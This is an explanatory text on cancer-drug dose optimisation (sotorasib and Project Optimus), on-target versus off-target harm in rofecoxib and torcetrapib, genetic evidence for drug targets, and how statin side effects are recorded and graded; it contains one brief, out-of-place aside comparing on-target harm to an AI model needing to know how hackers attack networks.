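| Mean score | | 50 | 60 | 58 |

The mean score for the middle dose is 0.36 × 100 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.54 × 40 = 60. The high dose shrinks more tumours (50% against 40%), but it causes severe toxicity in 30% of patients, against 10% for the middle dose. Researchers who measured only toxicity and accepted a rate of up to 30% would choose the high dose, but the middle dose has the higher mean score. In a real trial, researchers update these estimates after each group of patients, exclude doses that are too toxic or clearly too weak, and give the next patients the dose with the best score.

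The answer depends on how much doctors and patients value a response. If they score a response with severe toxicity at 80 and the absence of both at 20, the means become 35, 50 and 54, so the high dose ranks first. Unlike a toxicity limit, the scores at least make this judgement explicit. Scoring is also difficult in practice because responses take longer to appear than early toxicities, and with ten patients at each dose, the difference between 40% and 50% is a single patient.

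### How Amgen arrived at 960 mg

KRAS is a protein that signals cells to grow. The G12C mutation, which occurs in about 13% of lung adenocarcinomas, leaves too much of it active. Researchers considered KRAS "undruggable" for most of four decades, partly because its smooth surface gave drugs nowhere to bind (FDA, 2023). Then they discovered a pocket in the protein. Sotorasib binds to this pocket and traps the mutant protein in its inactive state.

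Amgen's first trial in patients tested 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg a day. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development*, a 2023 review, notes that none of the 129 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity and that the early trials gave no evidence of a better response at higher doses. The trial therefore did not identify a maximum tolerated dose (MTD), and 960 mg was just the highest dose tested.

Higher doses also hardly raised exposure, the total amount of drug in the blood over time. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that exposure was similar from 180 to 960 mg because the gut could not absorb more. Measuring blood levels, which helps doctors find the right dose of digoxin, would have supported a lower dose here. The unabsorbed drug passes through the gut and may cause diarrhoea. If so, a higher dose could cause more diarrhoea with little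 added benefit, because the benefit depends on how much drug reaches the blood.

Amgen knew this argument. In The Cancer Letter's *What's the right dose of sotorasib?* (2023), the Chicago cancer pharmacologist Mark Ratain described a provisional patent application that the company filed in March 2021, three months after asking the FDA to approve 960 mg. All 33 claims were for 240 mg. In a later version, Amgen added that the lower dose should give exposure similar to that from 960 mg, and above the level that blocks 90% of the target's signalling in cells. Companies patent many things they don't intend to sell, so the filings don't prove that Amgen thought 240 mg was better.

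FDA (2021) granted sotorasib accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on an early sign of benefit while it runs a trial to confirm that benefit. The early sign was tumour shrinkage in 36% of 124 patients, all of whom took 960 mg. FDA said that clinical data and modelling supported this dose, but it required a trial to test whether a lower dose would have a similar effect. In its approval letter, FDA cited the known risk of side effects, including those in the gut, as the reason for this trial and gave Amgen until October 2022 to complete it.

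*Dose Finding in Oncology*, a 2022 article, explains why companies rarely run such trials unprompted. If the high dose works well enough for approval, testing a lower one costs money and gains the company little. The company has even less reason to pay for that test when the drug is as promising as sotorasib.

### The comparison with 240 mg

Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2023), in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, reported the trial that the FDA had asked for. All the patients had advanced lung cancer that earlier treatment had failed to control, and both the patients and their doctors knew which dose each patient was taking. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Severe events are those of grade 3 or above on the standard five-point scale. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. Those for differences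 between percentages are simple calculations from the number of patients.

| Outcome | 960 mg (104 patients) | 240 mg (105 patients) | 960 mg compared with 240 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | 32.7% | 24.8% | 8 points more (4 fewer to 20 more) |
| Median progression-free survival | 5.4 months | 5.6 months | Hazard ratio 0.95 (0.67–1.35) |
| Median overall survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months | Hazard ratio 0.75 (0.53–1.07) |
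| Severe adverse events, any cause | 61.5% | 49.0% | 13 points more (1 fewer to 26 more) |
| Severe adverse events attributed to the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% | 16 points more (4 to 28 more) |

Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues state in their later journal article, *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, that the study was not powered for formal hypothesis testing. It was much too small for that: by the sample-size formula for benefit endpoints, a trial would need about 510 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between response rates of 24.8% and 32.7%. For survival, power depends on the number of deaths, and detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75 with the same power takes about 4 × 7.85 ÷ (ln 0.75)², or 380 deaths. Amgen's *Background Information for the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2023) lists 60 deaths at 960 mg and 69 at 240 mg.

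The trial therefore can't show whether the higher dose prolongs life. The range of uncertainty around the survival estimate runs from a reduction in the death rate of nearly half to a small increase. If the extra drug were doing more to the tumour, one would expect it to delay the cancer's growth, but the higher dose seemed to delay death without doing so. That makes chance a more plausible explanation for the survival difference, but doesn't rule out a real effect.

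The evidence on harm is somewhat stronger, but it depends on which events one counts. The difference between doses is clearest in the events that doctors blamed on sotorasib. Those doctors knew the dose, and may have been readier to blame the drug in a patient taking eight tablets a day than in one taking two. The difference in severe events from any cause doesn't depend on that judgement, but its interval just includes zero. Severe pneumonia was more common at the lower dose, occurring in 5.8% of patients on 240 mg and 1.0% on 960 mg, though with so many kinds of event this could easily be chance.

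### The case for each dose

In its statement *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results*, Amgen argued that 960 mg had the better balance of benefit and risk, citing the higher response rate and longer survival. Hochmair and colleagues' conference report, which Amgen funded, adds that doctors could generally manage the side effects by interrupting or reducing the dose.

Amgen also cited a trial in bowel cancer with the same mutation, where patients took sotorasib with another drug, panitumumab. Fierce Pharma reported that tumours responded in 26% of patients on 960 mg and 6% on 240 mg, and that median progression-free survival was 5.6 months on the higher dose and 3.9 months on the lower. With about 53 patients in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap in response. This is probably the best evidence for the higher dose, although the trial's plan did not include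 comparing the two doses and the result may not apply to lung cancer.

Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, argue for 240 mg. They point out that no measure of benefit in the lung cancer trial differed significantly between the doses, while severe side effects attributed to the drug nearly doubled at the higher dose. They discuss progression-free survival in the bowel cancer trial, which both doses improved by similar margins over the standard treatment, but they don't discuss the response rates. They note that sotorasib's list price is about $21,000 a month, and that a month's supply at the higher dose would last a patient on 240 mg four months. They think this gives Amgen a strong financial motive to defend the higher dose.

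Their main argument is that the two doses produce identical exposure, so the higher one cannot work better. *Hepatotoxicity in patients with non-small cell lung cancer treated with sotorasib*, a study of patients in ordinary treatment, offers some support. It reports a median blood level just before the next dose of 99 ng/mL on 960 mg and 109 ng/mL on lower doses. But in the randomized lung cancer trial, Hochmair and colleagues report that both exposure and peak level were 1.3 times as high on 960 mg. The exposures were therefore not identical, though the difference is small for four times as much drug and may not matter if 240 mg already blocks nearly all the mutant KRAS. If a higher exposure does help, Strohbehn and colleagues suggest testing 240 mg twice a day, since absorption is limited and two small doses should be absorbed better than one large one.

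Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Amgen would keep the approved dose unless a lower dose is shown to be as good, while the critics want proof of extra benefit before patients accept extra toxicity. The choice is close under the utilities from the invented example. If we count severe events attributed to the drug, the mean score under the first set of utilities is 47 for 240 mg and 45 for 960 mg. Under the second set, which values a response more highly, the means are 36 and 39. For each additional tumour response at 960 mg, about two more patients had a severe drug-related event. Someone who would accept that trade should prefer the higher dose, if the estimates are right. These scores leave out survival, and a real gain in survival would matter more than either tumour response or severe events.

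FDA didn't settle the question publicly. According to Amgen (2023), the agency concluded that the company had fulfilled its obligation to compare doses and that 960 mg would remain the dose under accelerated approval. Amgen only had to carry out the trial to fulfill that obligation, so the conclusion doesn't show whether FDA thought the higher dose was better. Strohbehn and colleagues suspect that FDA may have lacked the authority to change the dose before full approval.

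In the same decision, FDA refused full approval because of problems with a different trial, which compared sotorasib at 960 mg with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy drug. Targeted Oncology's *FDA Rejects sNDA for Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC* (2024) reports that FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that the trial's main result, a gain of about a month in progression-free survival, could not be reliably interpreted. More patients had dropped out of the docetaxel group, and overall survival was no better on sotorasib. Amgen has until February 2028 to complete another confirmatory trial.

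By then doctors may have switched from sotorasib to divarasib, a newer drug for the same mutation. *Dr Skoulidis on Divarasib vs Sotorasib or Adagrasib in KRAS G12C–Mutated NSCLC* (2026) reports that divarasib met its overall survival endpoint early in a trial against sotorasib or a similar drug, adagrasib. OncLive's *Krascendo 1 Survival Data Position Divarasib to Reset Second-Line Standards* (2026) presents it as a likely new standard for patients whose first treatment has failed.

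### Project Optimus

FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. The programme's web page, *Project Optimus*, encourages companies to compare a range of doses in randomized trials as early as possible. The guidance that followed in August 2024 is not legally binding, but FDA can halt a trial if the company hasn't justified the dose.

The guidance recommends randomly assigning patients to two or more doses before the company applies for approval. FDA reasons that waiting may expose many patients to a poorly tolerated dose, and that a dose comparison can be hard to complete once a drug is on sale. FDA also suggests considering blinding, because people may assume that a higher dose works better. Researchers should compare how often patients at each dose interrupt, reduce or stop treatment, and should consider asking patients about their symptoms.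 FDA doesn't accept an accelerated timetable or the difficulty of making tablets in several strengths as an excuse for skipping this work.

However, the trial doesn't have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another, or even no worse. FDA asks only for enough patients to assess safety and activity at each dose. This keeps the trials affordable, but many will end inconclusively, as sotorasib's did. If two doses have the same true response rate of 30%, and 50 patients take each, the observed rates will differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. The company then has to decide whether the difference is a real advantage or chance.

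Companies and patients have worried more about delay. In Citeline's *Cancer Drug Dose Optimization Benefits Include Better Pivotal Trial Retention*, FDA and industry representatives reply that they expect better doses to keep more patients in the later trials and reduce the chance that toxicity will force a drug off the market. Richard Pazdur, then head of FDA's cancer centre, compared relying on an uncertain dose to building a house on quicksand.

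FDA ordered the dose comparison for sotorasib in May 2021, and Amgen had the first results about 17 months later. If FDA had withheld approval until then, and Amgen had started the comparison no earlier, many patients would have died waiting, since median survival in the trial was about a year. On the other hand, Amgen states that more than 15,000 people had received the drug by the end of 2023. If they all took 960 mg, and the trial's estimate is right, roughly 2,500 of them had a severe drug-related event that they would have avoided on 240 mg. Comparing the doses earlier, alongside the first trials of effectiveness, would have reduced both harms, and FDA now recommends doing so.

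### Has practice changed?

The broadest figures come from an analysis of 367 phase 1 cancer trials conducted between 2021 and 2024. According to MedPath's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives 27% Surge in Bayesian Trial Designs*, the share using Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%, and 30% of trials included a plan for optimizing the dose. The rise in Bayesian designs is weak evidence of the change FDA wants, because MedPath's examples include BOIN and continual reassessment, which in their standard forms are still used to find the MTD, only more efficiently. The 30% figure is more relevant, and it implies that about 70% of the trials had no plan for optimizing the dose. Most of the trials started before FDA issued its final guidance.

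Pharmacy Times (2025) cites three recent approvals as signs of a shift: tarlatamab (like sotorasib, an Amgen drug), trastuzumab deruxtecan and sunvozertinib. These examples show that companies can win approval while following the new approach, but not how many do.

Statisticians are still working out how to judge the results. *Dose optimisation in oncology*, a 2026 trade article from pharmaphorum, describes a proposal to compare pairs of patients on different doses, first on disease control and then, if they tie, on side effects. FDA began a research project on dose-selection methods in September 2025 and acknowledges in its project description that the best way to find an optimal dose through randomized trials is still unknown.

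## Rofecoxib and torcetrapib, harm from the intended target and from another

A lower dose is an improvement only if it reduces a drug's harm more than its benefit. If the two fall together, researchers need to know how the drug causes the harm. On-target harm comes from acting on the molecule the drug was designed to act on, and off-target harm comes from acting on something else. Digoxin's dangerous heart rhythms are on-target, because blocking the sodium pump both strengthens the heartbeat and disrupts its rhythm.

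Chemists can often remove off-target harm by altering the drug so it no longer binds to the wrong molecule. That doesn't work for on-target harm, because a drug that didn't act on its target would lose its benefit too. (An AI model likewise could hardly help defend networks without knowing how hackers attack them.) Doctors may still be able to separate benefit from harm by tissue, for example with an inhaled drug that mostly stays in the lungs. Otherwise they have to find a dose that does enough good, or patients who are unlikely to suffer the harm.

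### How rofecoxib spared the stomach

Injured tissue makes prostaglandins, chemicals that cause swelling and make nerves more sensitive to pain. Two similar enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, carry out an early step in making them. COX-1 is active all the time, and its products protect the stomach lining and help platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, stick together. Cells make COX-2 mainly where there is inflammation. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen relieve pain by blocking COX-2, but they also damage the stomach by blocking COX-1. By one estimate from the 1990s, these drugs killed 16,500 Americans a year.

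If COX-2 is the target, the stomach damage is off-target harm. Merck removed it by making a more selective drug, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx from 1999), which blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1.

But COX-2 also helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which widens them and keeps platelets from clumping. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which has the opposite effects. Naproxen reduces both substances, while rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which favours clotting. *Cyclo-Oxygenase (COX) Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review, describes the loss of a COX-2 product as a hypothesis about why these drugs harm the heart. If this is correct, the same selectivity that made the drug safer for the stomach also made it more dangerous for the heart.

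### The VIGOR trial

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported a trial called VIGOR, which compared the two drugs in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The median follow-up was nine months. The drugs relieved arthritis equally well. The primary endpoint was harm to the stomach or upper gut, defined as a symptomatic ulcer, bleeding, perforation or obstruction.

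The table also includes a later count of heart attacks by the journal's editors. Intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) | Rofecoxib compared with naproxen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stomach or upper gut events | 56 | 121 | 0.5 (0.3–0.6) |
| The most serious of these | 16 | 37 | 0.4 (0.2–0.8) |
| Heart attacks, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
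| Heart attacks, full count | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |

On the full count, patients on rofecoxib had 65 fewer stomach events than patients on naproxen, including 21 fewer serious ones, but 16 more heart attacks. The extra heart attacks make rofecoxib much less attractive than it looks from the halving of stomach events alone. Death rates were similar, at 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.4% on naproxen.

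The article gave the heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and presented the difference as a reduction in risk from naproxen. This was plausible because naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does, and aspirin prevents heart attacks. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a later review, points out that the trial was inconclusive on this because it had no placebo group.

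However, for this theory to explain a fivefold difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of them, whereas aspirin typically prevents a quarter to a third. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, naproxen would have to prevent 40%. According to the Australian article *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, regulators in several countries nevertheless accepted the explanation.

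### Three missing heart attacks

The published count left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that published the trial, made this public in *Expression of Concern*. They had known about the three cases since 2001 but assumed that the trial's authors had learned of them too late to include them. A Merck memo that emerged in a lawsuit then showed that at least two of the authors had known four and a half months before publication.

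Adding the three cases hardly changes the overall ratio, but it matters more for another of the article's conclusions. About 4% of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke for which doctors recommend aspirin, but were not taking it. These patients had 8 of the 21 published heart attacks, all eight while taking rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that the difference between the drugs was not significant in the other patients, which could suggest that rofecoxib was safe for people without such a history. All three missing cases were among those other patients. Including them raises the number of heart attacks in that group from 9 to 12 on rofecoxib, against 4 on naproxen, and the ratio from 2.25 to 3.00.

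The editors called the article's conclusion misleading. The corrected difference is still not quite significant, with an interval from 0.91 to 12.8. But the original interval ran from 0.63 to 10, so even the original data did not show that these patients were safe.

Investigators counted stomach events until the end of the trial but stopped counting heart events earlier, so the three heart attacks that happened in between were left out. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the two cutoff dates were about two weeks apart. The editors' tables suggest a longer gap, with 383 more person-years on rofecoxib by the later date, or about five weeks for each patient. Two weeks would have added at most 155 person-years. The editors partly estimated these figures, but the discrepancy is large.

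The early closing date for counting heart attacks distorted the comparison between benefit and harm, because readers saw the stomach benefit over the whole trial and the heart attacks over only part of it. An early date doesn't bias the comparison between the two drugs if the people who choose it don't know the results, since it applies to both groups.

Merck replied, CMAJ reported, that the three heart attacks occurred after a cutoff date chosen in advance and so did not belong in the primary analysis. Schnitzer added that the independent safety board had set the date, and that investigators outside Merck learned of the cases only six months after publication. He considered a fourfold and a fivefold risk essentially the same, and said that researchers must not change their rules after seeing the data.

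That rule suits a primary endpoint because it stops researchers from choosing the date that gives the best result. But the article could have kept the planned count and mentioned the later cases beside it. The researchers also said that the trial's design did not include a separate analysis of heart events. Independent committees had reviewed these events for a future pooled analysis, because the researchers expected that naproxen might prevent some clots. So they had foreseen a difference in heart attacks and collected the data, but had not made heart attacks an endpoint of the trial. The journal's editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that the article should have given stomach and heart events roughly equal coverage.

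### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevents new bowel polyps in people who have already had some. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 had thrombotic events (those caused by clots) on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rate was roughly twice as high on rofecoxib, and naproxen could not explain the difference because nobody in the comparison group was taking it.

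Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* describes a 2009 analysis of published and unpublished trials indicating that the excess over placebo was detectable as early as 2001. Much of the data became available only through litigation.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. It multiplies that number by APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to estimate a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. This estimate is probably much too high, since patients in APPROVe were meant to take the drug for three years and many ordinary users took it for weeks.

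Evidence from other drugs supports the view that the harm was on-target. Parecoxib and valdecoxib, which also block COX-2, increased heart attacks and strokes in patients who took them for only ten days after heart surgery. In December 2004 Pfizer stopped a polyp trial of another COX-2 drug, celecoxib, for the same reason. Drugs with different chemical structures are unlikely to share an off-target effect. But the evidence on celecoxib is mixed, and doctors still prescribe it.

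Excluding the 4% of VIGOR patients who should have been taking aspirin would have reduced the excess of heart attacks on rofecoxib from 16 to 8, and presumably preserved most of the stomach benefit. The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors can partly separate an on-target harm from the benefit by choosing patients more carefully, even when chemists can't separate them. Doctors can also protect the stomach by prescribing an older painkiller with a drug that reduces stomach acid.

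### Torcetrapib and the ILLUMINATE trial

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. The drug blocks CETP, a blood protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL, which carries the "bad" cholesterol that builds up in artery walls. Blocking CETP therefore raises HDL and lowers LDL cholesterol.

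In the ILLUMINATE trial, about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease took torcetrapib or placebo on top of atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% after a year on torcetrapib, which would have made the drug look like a great success if HDL had been the only measure. But 93 patients died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.58, confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), and major cardiovascular events rose by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days instead of the planned four and a half years.

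Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die, even though high blood pressure was the obvious explanation for the deaths. Deaths were more common in patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which can be signs of excess aldosterone.

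Both findings have the same weakness as the comparisons of digoxin blood levels, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a large or small change. For example, patients who took their tablets most regularly may have both had the largest rises in blood pressure and looked after themselves better in other ways.

The trial's investigators suspected an off-target effect but could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Later experiments found that torcetrapib raises blood pressure in mice, which have no CETP, and makes human adrenal cells release aldosterone in the laboratory. These effects are therefore off-target, but the experiments don't show that they caused the deaths.

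### Later drugs that block CETP

Torcetrapib probably killed patients through something other than CETP, because three other drugs that block CETP went through large trials and none of them increased deaths. Two of them, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, didn't prevent heart attacks either. The third, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9% in a trial of about 30,000 people, but Merck decided not to apply for approval.

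They also undermine the original reason for blocking CETP. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a conference poster from NewAmsterdam Pharma, attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL cholesterol, citing genetic studies and reanalyses of trials. The company has an interest in this view because it is developing a newer CETP drug, obicetrapib, to lower LDL.

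Obicetrapib is the first drug of this type to reach the market. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026) reports that the Commission approved it in September 2026 and required further evidence of efficacy after approval. In pooled one-year data reported in ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk*, LDL cholesterol fell by 38% on obicetrapib and 5% on placebo, and cardiovascular events were less common on obicetrapib.

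Only 123 of the 2,884 patients had such an event, far too few to measure a realistic benefit. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, a professor at Imperial College London, estimates that lowering LDL cholesterol by 38 mg/dL reduces cardiovascular events by 22%. Obicetrapib lowered it by 30 mg/dL more than placebo did, so by his estimate it should prevent about 18% of events. A trial with two equal groups needs roughly 800 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

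The evidence on harm is encouraging but limited. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports serious adverse event rates of 12.5% on obicetrapib and 13.9% on placebo. But with twice as many patients on the drug as on placebo, reliably detecting an increase in deaths as large as torcetrapib's would require about 170 deaths. Fewer patients than that had any cardiovascular event in the pooled trials.

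The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) lists hypertension among obicetrapib's most common side effects. In *Fixed dose Combination of Obicetrapib and Ezetimibe for Reduction of LDL Cholesterol* (2025), a 12-week trial, doctors increased blood-pressure treatment in 4% of patients on obicetrapib and 2% on placebo, a difference of two people with about 100 patients in each group. Neither source shows that obicetrapib shares torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, but the deaths on that related drug are a good reason to keep checking blood pressure closely.

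PREVAIL, a trial with more than 9,000 patients, should show both benefit and harm much more clearly. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) has planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in early 2027. If the trial doesn't stop early, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*.

### Genes that imitate a drug

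It took years of trials with other drugs to show that blocking CETP was probably not what killed patients on torcetrapib. Genetics can sometimes provide similar evidence before anyone takes a drug. Some people inherit a gene variant that gives them less of a drug's target, or a less active form of it. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so carriers and non-carriers tend to be alike in other ways, much like the groups in a randomized trial. In a method called Mendelian randomization, researchers compare the two groups. If carriers suffer the harm more often than non-carriers, it is probably on-target, and if they don't, the drug probably causes it in some other way.

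People with variants that reduce CETP activity have higher HDL cholesterol but no detectable rise in blood pressure, which agrees with the experiments in mice. How much this proves depends on the size of the study. Suppose that a variant has a tenth of torcetrapib's effect on CETP. If blocking CETP caused the 5 mmHg rise in blood pressure, carriers should have a rise of about 0.5 mmHg. Blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of around 20 mmHg, so for 80% power researchers need

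n = 2 × 7.85 × 20² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 25,000 people in each group

Large genetic databases have enough people for this, but a study of 2,000 carriers would probably find nothing even if the harm were on-target.

Companies also use such evidence to choose targets. They chose the clotting protein factor XI, for example, because people born with very little of it rarely bleed without an injury. But the method can only test the effects of acting on the target. Even a perfect study of the CETP gene before 2006 would not have revealed the harm from torcetrapib, because a variant in that gene does not reproduce the drug's effect on the adrenal glands.

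Genetic evidence can also be wrong about the target. A variant usually has a small effect that lasts from conception, and the body may adapt to it. A drug may block nearly all of the target within days in someone who is already ill. A harm that appears only when the target is almost completely blocked would not show up in carriers of a weak variant. Variants also act in every tissue that uses the gene, including some that a drug may never reach. Some also affect neighbouring genes, so a harm in carriers may have nothing to do with the target.

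A recent failure shows how far genetic evidence and trial results can differ, although it concerns benefit rather than harm. Genetic studies strongly suggest that lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle, causes heart disease. But Campbell reports that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers it, did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease. Ray still thinks the particle causes disease, but suggests that treatment may have to start earlier, last longer or focus on people with higher levels. The same problem of timing applies to harm. If low activity of a target causes damage only over several decades, people with a genetic variant that lowers its activity will show the damage, but a patient who starts the drug at 65 may not live long enough to be affected.

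## Statins and how side effects are recorded, graded and attributed

Rofecoxib and torcetrapib caused heart attacks and deaths, which are hard to overlook. Most side effects are vaguer complaints, such as aches, tiredness or poor sleep, which people also have without taking any drug. Statins lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes, and their labels list many such complaints. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 of the listed effects in data from blinded trials and found a statistically significant increase in only four.

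Suppose a woman in a statin trial has aching thighs. Before the ache can appear in a results table, somebody has to hear about it, write it down, grade it, code it, judge its cause and count it. The final figure depends on how they do each step.

### Asked or volunteered

The woman's report of muscle pain is solicited if trial staff ask about it and spontaneous if she brings it up herself. Direct questions pick up more complaints, many of them trivial, while spontaneous reports miss symptoms that people find embarrassing or blame on their age. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, pooled 19 placebo-controlled statin trials. First-year reports of muscle pain or weakness ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, because staff in some trials asked about symptoms much more actively than in others.

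Some trials might not have recorded the ache at all. Four of the 19, with 38% of the participants, mainly collected serious events, and three of these also collected a selected list of other events.

After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients can also send spontaneous reports to regulators. *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory* (Halpern, 2026) describes how such reports led the FDA to add memory loss to statin labels in 2012. The new text described the reports as rare and the symptoms as generally not serious, and gave a median of three weeks for them to clear up after patients stopped the drug. But many people at the age when doctors prescribe statins become forgetful anyway, and these reports have no control group. They are more useful for a rare harm that hardly ever occurs without the drug, because even a few cases stand out.

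### Severe and serious

Trial staff call an adverse event "severe" if it is intense, and "serious" if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. A migraine can be severe without being serious, while a mild heart attack that puts someone in hospital overnight is serious. Companies must report unexpected serious reactions to regulators within days.

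Cancer trials grade severity on a standard scale, the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025).

| Grade | General meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with few or no symptoms and no need for treatment |
| 2 | Moderate, needing minor treatment or interfering with tasks such as cooking and shopping |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening, needing hospital care or interfering with washing and dressing |
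| 4 | Life-threatening, needing urgent treatment |
| 5 | Death related to the event |

The woman's ache would be grade 2 if it made shopping difficult and grade 3 if it made getting dressed difficult. These general grades don't account for how long an event lasts, so a day of moderate pain and a year of it can both be grade 2.

Before the first version of the scale appeared in 1983, doctors used their own terms and grades, which made trials hard to compare, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. Researchers now also use the grades to define dose-limiting toxicities.

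### What version 6.0 changed

The institute published version 6.0 in July 2025. It revised the grading of heart problems and of side effects from immune therapies, and it changed the rules for patients whose laboratory results were already abnormal when they joined a trial. *CTCAE v6.0* (Dennis and Fawcett, 2026) compares the old and new rules for alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. For patients who start with a high level, the grade depends on the ratio of their later level to their starting level.

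| Grade | Version 5.0 | Version 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1 to 1.5 times |
| 2 | Above 3 to 5 times | Above 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | Above 5 to 20 times | Above 2 to 4 times, if the starting level was at most 5 times the normal limit |
| 4 | Above 20 times | Above 4 times |

A patient's level might start at 110 units per litre, twice the normal limit of 55, and rise to 300. This rise, to 2.7 times the starting level, is grade 1 under version 5.0 and grade 3 under version 6.0. A drug may therefore seem to cause more severe liver problems when tested under version 6.0 than it would under version 5.0. The institute has published a guide that matches old terms and grades to new ones, but regrading this patient correctly would require the original blood results.

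Version 6.0 also corrects the rule for abnormal starting levels. The old rule included abnormally low levels, so a patient whose ALT rose from below normal to normal could receive a grade for liver toxicity.

However, Dennis and Fawcett found a new gap. If a patient's level starts at 280 units, just over five times the normal limit, and rises to 840, it has tripled. That rise is too large for grade 2 and too small for grade 4, and grade 3 excludes patients who started that high, so the patient gets no grade. Dennis and Fawcett suspect an error in the grade 3 rule, though they concede that such a value may never occur. A more common problem is that version 6.0 has no instructions for grading the starting level, which analysts must do to show how patients' grades changed during treatment.

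### Letting patients grade their own symptoms

A doctor may consider aching thighs too minor to write down, or may record a lower grade than the patient would choose. In cancer trials, patients have repeatedly reported symptoms that their doctors did not record. The National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (PRO-CTCAE) lets patients report symptoms directly, in more than 60 languages. They typically rate how often they had a symptom in the past week, how bad it was and how much it interfered with daily life.

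Doctors still have to record harms that patients can't feel, such as a raised liver enzyme. The woman is the best judge of whether her thighs ache, but she has no special knowledge of why. If she knows she is taking a statin and has read that statins cause muscle pain, her report may be more biased than her doctor's.

### One harm under five names

Next, a coder translates the written complaint into a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges its terms in five levels. "Muscle ache", for example, is a lowest level term, close to what a patient might say. It belongs to the preferred term "myalgia", which falls under the broader groups "muscle pains", then "muscle disorders", and finally a system organ class covering all disorders of muscles, bones and connective tissue.

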